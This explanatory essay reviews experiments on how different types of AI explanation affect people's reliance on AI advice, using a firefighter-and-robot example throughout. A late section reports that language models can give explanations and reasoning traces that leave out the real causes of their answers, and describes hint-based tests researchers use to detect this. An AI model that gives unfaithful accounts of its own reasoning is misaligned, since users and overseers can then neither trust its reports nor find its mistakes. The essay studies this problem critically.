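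The researchers expected attributions to raise accuracy the most. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they decided beforehand to count a result as significant only if p was below 0.01. By that threshold, no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy, although the paper's abstract says that counterfactuals did. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), followed by attributions (p = 0.035).

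A further, unplanned analysis separated the cases by whether the AI was right. Counterfactuals had a main effect of 0.87 on the log-odds of a correct decision, with an adjustment of −0.84 for cases where the AI was right. On the usual reading of such a model, the effect was 0.87 when the AI was wrong and almost nothing (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03) when it was right. Cau and Spano describe the explanations as encouraging people to follow correct predictions. The figures fit better with people rejecting more of the wrong ones, which would be the more valuable effect. But the set included only three wrong predictions, so another experiment would have to confirm this.

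Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the bar chart. Participants in Silva and colleagues' experiment had rated counterfactuals highest, and the difference probably comes from how the two experiments presented them. Silva and colleagues used a hand-written sentence about one change, which is easier to follow than three altered applications with eleven attributes each, even with the changes highlighted. The similar past applications had almost the same layout as the counterfactuals but no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or effort, so layout alone probably doesn't explain any benefit the counterfactuals had.

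### When confidence has the largest effect

In the loan experiment, the AI's confidence affected people's decisions more clearly than any explanation did. High confidence multiplied the odds of following the AI by about 3.4 and made decisions feel easier by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The table shows how often people followed the AI, averaged over the applications of each kind.

| AI's confidence | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
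|---|---|---|
| High | 88% | 79% |
| Low | 57% | 72% |

The AI's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right in this set of applications. It was right in two of the four cases where it was confident and in three of the four where it was not. Accepting every confident prediction and reversing every unsure one would have led to three right decisions out of eight, while always following the AI would have led to five. Participants were right 52% of the time on average, or in about four of the eight cases.

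The software calculated the figures from a measure of the model's uncertainty, so they were not really chances of being right, either. The low ones ranged from 9% to 43%. An AI that chooses between "accept" and "reject" with only a 9% chance of being right should give the other answer. Participants could hardly have known that the 9% meant something else. The robot's 70%, by contrast, is an estimated chance of being right.

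The same two researchers later combined part of these data with a similar experiment on job applicants. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) compared attributions with explanations based on rules or on summaries of how the model works in general. The analysis included 242 people, and confidence was the strongest predictor of accurate decisions. The coefficients of their statistical model imply these rates:

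| AI's confidence | Accuracy with rules or summaries | Accuracy with attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

However, this analysis covers only cases where the AI was right, so an accurate decision was one that followed the AI. A display that always read "99% sure" might have done very well. The advantage of attributions (p = 0.03) has the same limitation. Attributions made people follow good advice more often, but this analysis can't show what people did with bad advice. Cau and Spano describe the AI systems in both experiments as calibrated, but their report on the loan experiment lists uncalibrated confidence among its limitations.

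A separate analysis covered 133 decisions in which the AI was both wrong and unsure. In these decisions, the effect of an attribution depended on a personality trait called need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People low in this trait copied the AI's mistake less often with an attribution than with a rule or summary, while people high in it copied the mistake more often.

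This result is fragile (p = 0.041), and the paper's percentages don't match its model. The paper reports a rate of about 28% for people low in the trait who saw rules or summaries, but the model's starting value for such people in the job task corresponds to about 81%. In the loan experiment, the trait made no detectable difference to accuracy or effort when people saw explanations. A designer would have little reason to give users a personality test before choosing their explanations.

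### Working in a team with the AI

In the experiments on lending and common-sense questions, the person has time to read, the AI only gives advice, and nobody gets hurt. Researchers in Delft and at the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research (TNO) have used tasks closer to the firefighter's search.

In a simulated pandemic, van der Waa and colleagues used confidence, attributive and contrastive explanations with experienced ambulance nurses. The study compared three ways for a nurse and an agent to share decisions, so it did not rank the explanations, but the researchers described what they expected each type to contribute.

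They would prefer a confidence explanation to include the reason for the agent's confidence, such as a review of how it did in similar situations. Because such a review takes time and effort, they suggest that explanations given under pressure include only the number of similar situations in which the agent was right. They consider attributions quick to read and useful for finding an agent's biases, but warn that attributions can create unjustified trust and leave out why a feature mattered. They think contrasts make an agent's reasoning easier to understand, as long as the agent uses the alternative the person has in mind.

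An agent can prepare a contrast if there are only two options, if the alternative is always the same, or if the person has time to name it. The choice between east and north has only two options, but the nurses' choice had three, because each patient could go to intensive care, a ward or home.

The nurses felt less in control, and less responsible, when the consequences of the team's decisions appeared much later. Explanations alone don't solve that problem. Van der Waa and colleagues say a person has meaningful control only if she has both the information to make a choice and enough time to act on it. They had noted that one disadvantage of one of their team designs was that people might ignore explanations under time pressure, and the nurses did make little use of them.

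*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (2022) describes a simulated rescue in which 72 people each worked with a virtual robot. Depending on the condition, the robot said nothing, reported what it was doing, reported this and gave its reasons, or adapted its messages to their relevance and the time pressure. Its reasons were mostly causal in the sense used here, because they explained its actions by what had led to them.

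Everyone did two versions of the task. In one, the person and the robot had four victims each and could work almost separately. In the other, they shared eight victims and depended on each other, because the robot could not carry critically injured adults or tell the children apart.

People trusted and understood the robot more when it communicated, and its messages did not appear to increase their workload. They relied on it more when it gave reasons. Reasons also improved situation awareness compared with silence, but only in the version where the person and the robot depended on each other. In that version, situation awareness was also more closely linked to the team's performance.

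That makes reasons look most valuable in close teamwork. The evidence is thin, though, with about 18 people for each style of communication. The experiment also compared giving reasons with not giving them, so it can't show whether a contrast or a counterfactual would have worked better than the robot's reasons.

### Which type came out ahead

The table sets these studies beside two earlier ones that compared types on a single task.

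| Study | Task | What people saw | People | Best on the task | Best in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Common-sense questions | Attributive, counterfactual, confidence, flow chart, similar cases | 286 | No detectable difference | Counterfactual; probabilities came last |
| Cau and Spano, loan experiment | Loan applications | Attributive, rule, counterfactual, similar cases, all with confidence | 288 | None reached the threshold; counterfactual came closest | Attributive easier to understand than counterfactual |
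| Cau and Spano, combined analysis | Loan and job applications | Attributive against rules or summaries, with high or low confidence | 242 | High confidence, then attributive, in cases where the AI was right | Not analysed |
| van der Waa and colleagues | Assigning patients to care | Confidence, attributive, contrastive | Ambulance nurses | No ranking | Called useful afterwards |
| *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* | Simulated rescue | Silence, status reports, reasons, adaptive messages | 72 | Reasons, for situation awareness in close teamwork | Any communication over silence, for trust |
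| Warren and colleagues | Predicting an app's output | Causal, counterfactual | 127 | Counterfactual over no explanation, but not over causal | Counterfactual over causal |
| Luebbers and colleagues | Treasure hunt | Contrastive sentences, maps | 91 | Contrastive sentences | Maps |

Counterfactuals were among the leading types most often, but they were also tested in several of the comparisons, and they led mostly in ratings or in results that missed the researchers' threshold. Contrastive explanations led in the only comparison that tested their effect on performance, but it compared them with maps, not with the other four types.

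### Why the rankings disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the experiments. The one with common-sense questions had about 36 people in each group. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Ratings of explanations often differ by that much. The gaps in ratings between the probabilities and the other explanations ranged from 0.6 to 1.1 standard deviations. Differences in accuracy tend to be smaller, so an experiment of this size can easily show which type people prefer without showing whether it helps them decide.

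Which type of explanation works best also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose one explanation persuades the firefighter to follow 90% of the robot's proposals, whether they are right or wrong. Another is informative, and with it she follows 80% of the right proposals and 40% of the wrong ones. She has two rooms to choose from, so she chooses the right one whenever she rejects a wrong proposal.

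| Robot's accuracy | Her accuracy with the persuasive explanation | Her accuracy with the informative one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 66% | 74% |
| 90% | 82% | 78% |

With the same two explanations, the persuasive one does better once the robot is right more than about 83% of the time. At the rescue robot's accuracy of 70%, the informative explanation would be the better choice. Experiments that include many cases where the AI fails will therefore tend to favour informative explanations, and analyses of only its successes will favour persuasive ones. The agent was right about 64% of the time in the common-sense questions and 62.5% in the loan experiment, but 100% of the time in the main analysis of the combined data.

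An explanation can only be informative if the person can check it against something. Participants could compare the agent's reasons about an imaginary person with their own common sense. They could check much less about a loan, because knowing that the applicant's income counted in favour doesn't show whether it should have. This may be why the number with the most obvious meaning, the AI's confidence, had such a strong effect there. The firefighter can't check the 70%, but she can check heat against what she knows about the boiler and distance against the corridor in front of her.

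Expertise affects what people can check, and most participants in these comparisons had little. In the loan experiment, participants rated their own experience with approving loans at 1.8 out of 5 on average. An experienced loan officer might have noticed an odd attribution that they missed, or found a counterfactual about income too obvious to be useful. Rankings from online volunteers are a reasonable starting point for a public-facing system, such as a bank's website, but a weaker guide to what would help a firefighter, who knows things the robot doesn't.

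The nurses showed that experts don't always have time to use what they know. Their behaviour suggests that differences between types shrink under pressure, when people may not read the explanations, and that length and timing matter more in an emergency than they did in the loan experiment, where people could study eleven attributes and three counterfactuals for as long as they liked. The struggling players who got more text from the adaptive robot also seem to have had too little time to use it.

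Difficulty can also have the opposite effect, making a longer explanation worth reading if there is time. In the later spacecraft experiment by Dutta and colleagues, detailed explanations helped most when the diagnosis was uncertain. An experimenter who uses only easy cases could therefore conclude that the shortest explanation is best, while one who uses only hard cases without a time limit could conclude that the longest is best.

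Which explanation helps also depends on the person's role. Someone who approves loans only has to judge the AI's answer. She doesn't need to know what it will do next, so a causal explanation that helps her predict its behaviour won't improve her accuracy. The same explanation could help a firefighter who is searching alongside a robot and has to know whether it is about to enter the east room or block the corridor. This fits the 2022 rescue experiment, in which reasons improved situation awareness only when the person and the robot depended on each other. It also fits the StarCraft experiment, in which people given causal chains did well on a test of predicting the agent's next action.

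## When explanations make users accept wrong answers

An explanation can make an answer more believable without giving the user a way to test it. Suppose nobody is in the east room and the heat there comes from the boiler. The robot's message is "Search east. The sensors picked up strong heat there, so it scored highest." The explanation is true, but it gives a firefighter who doesn't know about the boiler a reason to enter the wrong room.

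A convincing explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers come with one more often than wrong answers do. Suppose 70 out of 100 of the robot's proposals are right. If 63 of the right proposals and 27 of the wrong ones sound convincing, then 63 of the 90 convincing proposals, or 70%, are right. That is the same share as among all 100, so the firefighter learns nothing from how convincing a proposal sounds. If only 12 of the wrong ones sounded convincing, 63 of the 75 convincing proposals, or 84%, would be right, and she would have good reason to trust a convincing proposal more.

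In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 students visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students answered alone, then again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's answer.

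| Stage | Right answers | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer significantly improved the students' accuracy but did not raise their confidence. The explanation slightly raised their confidence (p = 0.010) without improving their accuracy (p = 0.96).

### When checking costs less than solving

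*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argued that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a route to the exit exists, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route.

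Even this check can only confirm that a route exists, because a line through a wall doesn't rule out other routes. It also helps little if the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest and shows a route to only one. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each. The firefighter has the same problem when a message describes only the east room, because it doesn't show that east is a better choice than north.

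Fok and Weld supported their argument with 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations in 24 of these did not let people verify the AI's answer, and they could not credit any of those explanations with making a person and an AI together more accurate than either alone. In the other five, the explanations did allow verification, and the pair was more accurate than either alone. The real division is probably less clear-cut, because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations when the results were already public.

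The same kind of explanation can also let users check an answer in one task but not in another. If the source is reliable, users can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm from a highlighted sentence that gives his birthplace. But highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to condemn the film.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats checking as a choice that weighs time and effort against benefits. Suppose searching the wrong room wastes two minutes. The robot is wrong 30% of the time, so a check that always caught its mistakes would save the firefighter 0.3 × 120 = 36 seconds on average. Radioing the control room to ask whether the boiler is running takes 20 seconds, so it is worth doing, but walking to both rooms to take her own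 readings takes a minute, which is longer than the time it would save.

Five experiments tested this idea with 731 people, who had to find the true exit of a maze from four options. The AI was right 80% of the time, and when it was wrong, its highlighted route went through a wall. Highlights did not notably change overreliance in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes, but reduced it in 50-by-50 mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone. Overreliance also fell more when the explanation was easy to read, such as a highlighted line instead of a list of turns, and when right answers earned more money.

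These experiments show that people will check an AI's answer when checking is easy and worthwhile, but not that most explanations make checking easy. Every wrong route contained a visible flaw, whereas the robot's sentence about heat in the east room contains none.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues tested this argument more recently in two further experiments. In one, 100 students each solved ten hard visual puzzles. In the other, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on six of the ten items. The researchers measured how often people followed the AI when it was right and how often they answered correctly when it was wrong.

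| Task | What people saw | Accuracy | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | No AI | 24.6% | – | – |
| Puzzles | AI's answer and a language model's explanation | 57.0% | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles | AI's answer and the probability of each option | 60.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic | AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic | AI's answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
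| Logic | AI's answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic | AI's answer and the probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The 57.0% follows from the other two figures in its row. Two more groups worked on the puzzles, one with only the AI's answer and one with heatmaps. All four groups with AI help were between 53.5% and 60.5% accurate. Each did significantly better than people without AI, but none differed significantly from the others. The overall test of recovery narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), even though the gap between explanations and probabilities looks large.

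On the logic questions, people who saw the language model's explanations were significantly more accurate than each of the other groups (p < 0.001). They were also the only group more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. The evidence on recovery from the AI's mistakes is weaker. The paper reports a significant overall difference, but the test statistic is identical to the one for accuracy, which is probably an error, and it reports no tests between pairs of groups. Even with these explanations, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

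The difference between the tasks fits the argument about effort fairly well. A reader can check each step of a verbal explanation against the text of a logic question, but has to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes to check it. However, the experts' explanations were also verbal, and they helped much less.

The experiments used different models as well as different tasks. For the puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations and a specialised image model supplied the probabilities. For the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 supplied both, and it often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. These poor probabilities may account for part of the advantage that explanations had on the logic questions.

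Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer to a puzzle whenever the AI's two highest probabilities were far apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer. They calculated this afterwards from the answers of people who had seen the probabilities, so the rule still needs its own test. But the result suggests that people used the probabilities less effectively than a simple rule could.

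### When the user cannot check the answer

Explanations can mislead readers most when they can't solve the problem at all. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) created this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by giving high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1 were correct, when half of them were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

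The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the solution. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), and a third saw the solution with a summary of the trace. The other two saw the solution with an explanation that a different model had written afterwards. For one of these groups, the explanation gave arguments only for the answer, and for the other it gave arguments both for and against it.

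| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest when people saw the solution without any explanation (47.3%) and lowest when they saw arguments on both sides (40.9%). These figures don't support the paper's claim that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust. Only the one-sided explanation made people accept more wrong answers than the solution alone did, and the increase was under four points.

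Explanations with arguments for both sides look the most promising, because people who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the paper reports no significance test for it.

If the effect is real, it also complicates the argument about verification, because these readers could not check either side's arguments but may still have noticed which side was weaker. A two-sided message would have a more practical benefit for the firefighter. From "Search east for the heat, unless a boiler is causing it", which takes 56 characters, she would know to check whether a boiler is the source.

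People also judged answers by their impression of the reasoning. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged them correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of answers and judged them correctly 66.7% of the time. A muddled trace may therefore be a useful warning, and making every trace more pleasant to read could remove that warning without improving the answers.

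### Persuasive wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested whether persuasive language causes such mistakes. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw a prose explanation that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

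Explanations in neutral language had the clearest effect on reliance. People who read them followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction (p = 0.03). The increase was weaker with persuasive explanations and tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because the exaggerated language put readers off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). The researchers had expected more persuasive language to make people follow the AI more and become less accurate.

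An unplanned analysis suggests why the extra reliance brought no gain. People without explanations followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. With explanations, they followed both more often, and in some conditions the increase was larger for wrong predictions. About 30% of people who got no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who got a persuasive one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

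Removing adjectives from the robot's messages would not solve the problem, because even a plain sentence like "More heat outweighs thicker smoke" could still persuade the firefighter to search the room with the boiler. The extremely persuasive style did have one clear drawback, since people took much longer to decide after reading it.

### Experts who can overrule the AI

The people in these experiments were mostly students or online workers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents in a tournament. The players had to make two kinds of decision about trust.

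On some questions, an agent could answer by itself unless its team had muted it beforehand. The team was delegating, since it had to judge the agent without seeing its answer. After one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ, its team muted it immediately. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting agents, but 73% of these decisions came later than they should have.

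On other questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two agents' answers would have been right 77.6% of the time, so the players and agents together did better than either could have alone.

Teams switched from a right answer to an agent's wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But in about half of all cases, the players had no answer or were unsure of theirs, and they then took an agent's answer 96.3% of the time. An agent was right in 73.4% of these cases, so the teams must have accepted a good number of wrong answers.

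Accepting the wrong answers was not necessarily a mistake. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by how a decision turned out and judging it by the odds at the time. A team with no idea of the answer is right to accept one from a system that is correct about three times in four. Likewise, a firefighter with no reason to prefer either room is right to follow the robot, even though judging by the outcome would count this as overreliance whenever the robot is wrong.

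Agreement with an agent misled teams more than any explanation did. When a team was wrong and one agent gave the same wrong answer, the team rejected the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time. The firefighter runs the same risk when she and the robot both rely on heat from the boiler.

Gor and colleagues also compared 57 features of the agents' explanations. A language model rated whether each explanation showed understanding of the question, and this rating predicted with 76% accuracy whether the answer was right. The players were drawn to more superficial signs, such as quotations, which predicted their choices with 70% accuracy. Only tying the answer to evidence in the question ranked high as a predictor of both correct answers and players' choices.

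In one round, an agent backed the players' answer with 95% confidence, but they dropped it because another agent, which was right, cited the question's text. When explanations cited specific clues, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. But the researchers did not assign explanations at random, so the agents that cited clues may simply have been better at the questions.

### Finding a mistake in the reasoning

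Some layouts may make an AI's reasoning harder to check, even for readers who want to check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people examine solutions by GPT-5 in six formats. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or facts from several texts. The researchers planted an error in one step of some solutions and left the others correct.

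| Format | Preferred it overall | Saw an error in a correct solution | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its use | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| The most common of several solutions | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

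The most popular format put a plan before the steps, but people who used it missed many of the planted errors. Perhaps a plan gives readers more to approve of without making any single step easier to check. People most often said errors were easiest to locate in the series of smaller problems, but they also saw errors that did not exist most often in that format. Plain steps did best on both measures.

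These percentages are based on very few judgements. The false alarm rates are consistent with 2 out of 26 judgements for plain steps and 5 out of 24 for the series of smaller problems, and the paper reports no significance tests for them. The experiment measured whether people could find errors, not whether they would have accepted a wrong answer. The results are stronger evidence that people's preferences are a poor guide to choosing a format than that plain steps are the best choice.

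### When the stated reason is not the real one

All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning it gives the AI's real reasons. The robot's formula is easy to explain faithfully because anyone can read which inputs it uses. But suppose the designer has a language model write the messages, and it produces "Search east. It is close to the stairs, where people often shelter." This sounds sensible and may be true, but stairs aren't in the formula. The message would also keep the firefighter from thinking of the boiler.

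Language models can also give unfaithful reasons for their own answers. A model produces its answer through a numerical calculation, then generates its explanation as more text through the same kind of calculation. Training rewards a model for right answers and for text that people like, neither of which requires the stated reason to match what produced the answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can influence it, but Lim and colleagues cite work by Turpin and others showing that a trace can also leave out factors that determined the answer.

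Researchers can look for such omissions by changing one thing in the question, such as adding a hint. If the answer changes to match the hint but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a cause of the answer. Users of commercial systems can't easily run this test, and they often see even less of the model's reasoning, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show summaries of the reasoning traces.

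People are poor at recognising faithful explanations by reading them. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of DeepSeek R1's own traces, but for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards without access to how R1 had worked. These answers show that an invented account can seem more revealing than the model's own, though they don't measure how faithful the traces were.

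Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the user can verify the answer. If the robot reports that someone is waving from the east window, the firefighter can look up and check, so it doesn't matter that the formula doesn't use a camera. Their argument is convincing when the explanation points to evidence she can check. It is weaker when she needs the robot's real reason to find its mistake, as she does with the boiler, and it doesn't apply when she wants to predict what the robot will do next.

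A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), 136 people identified bird species with an AI whose explanations were sometimes incorrect. *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a related paper by Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, gives an example in which the AI correctly identifies a cerulean warbler but describes it as a small bird with a white belly and a grey head. A user who sees that the head is blue has a good reason to reject the right answer.

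*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises research on incorrect explanations. They made people, especially non-experts, less accurate at identifying birds. In a later experiment on architectural styles, incorrect explanations also made people worse at the task once the AI was removed, apparently because people had learned from the wrong explanations as well as the correct ones.

### What a user can check without trusting the AI

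The five types differ in how much they give a user to check for herself. For the firefighter, the division looks like this.

| Type | What she can check | What she has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attributive | Whether the readings are right | How much each reading counted |
| Causal | Whether the events happened, and what else could have caused them | That these events led to the proposal |
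| Contrastive | Whether the rooms differ as described | That the differences justify the order |
| Counterfactual | Which side of the threshold her own reading falls on | That the threshold is where the robot says it is |
| Confidence | Nothing in a single case | The number itself |

Causal and contrastive explanations are the easiest for her to check because they refer to something in the building. She can ask what is producing the heat, or look down both corridors and compare the smoke. A counterfactual is just as easy to check if she has an instrument that measures what the robot's does, but without one, "above 0.5" means little to her.

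Attributions are harder to check. She can confirm that the east room is hot, but not that heat added 3 points, and people easily read too much into such numbers. An attribution can still expose a serious flaw if it gives a large share to something irrelevant, such as the room's number. A confidence figure doesn't reveal such flaws, and the fire service should test its calibration before the robot enters a building.

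She can't learn from any of these checks whether someone is in the east room. Even if the readings are accurate and there is no boiler, the heat may come from a smouldering mattress, and she will only find that out by opening the door.
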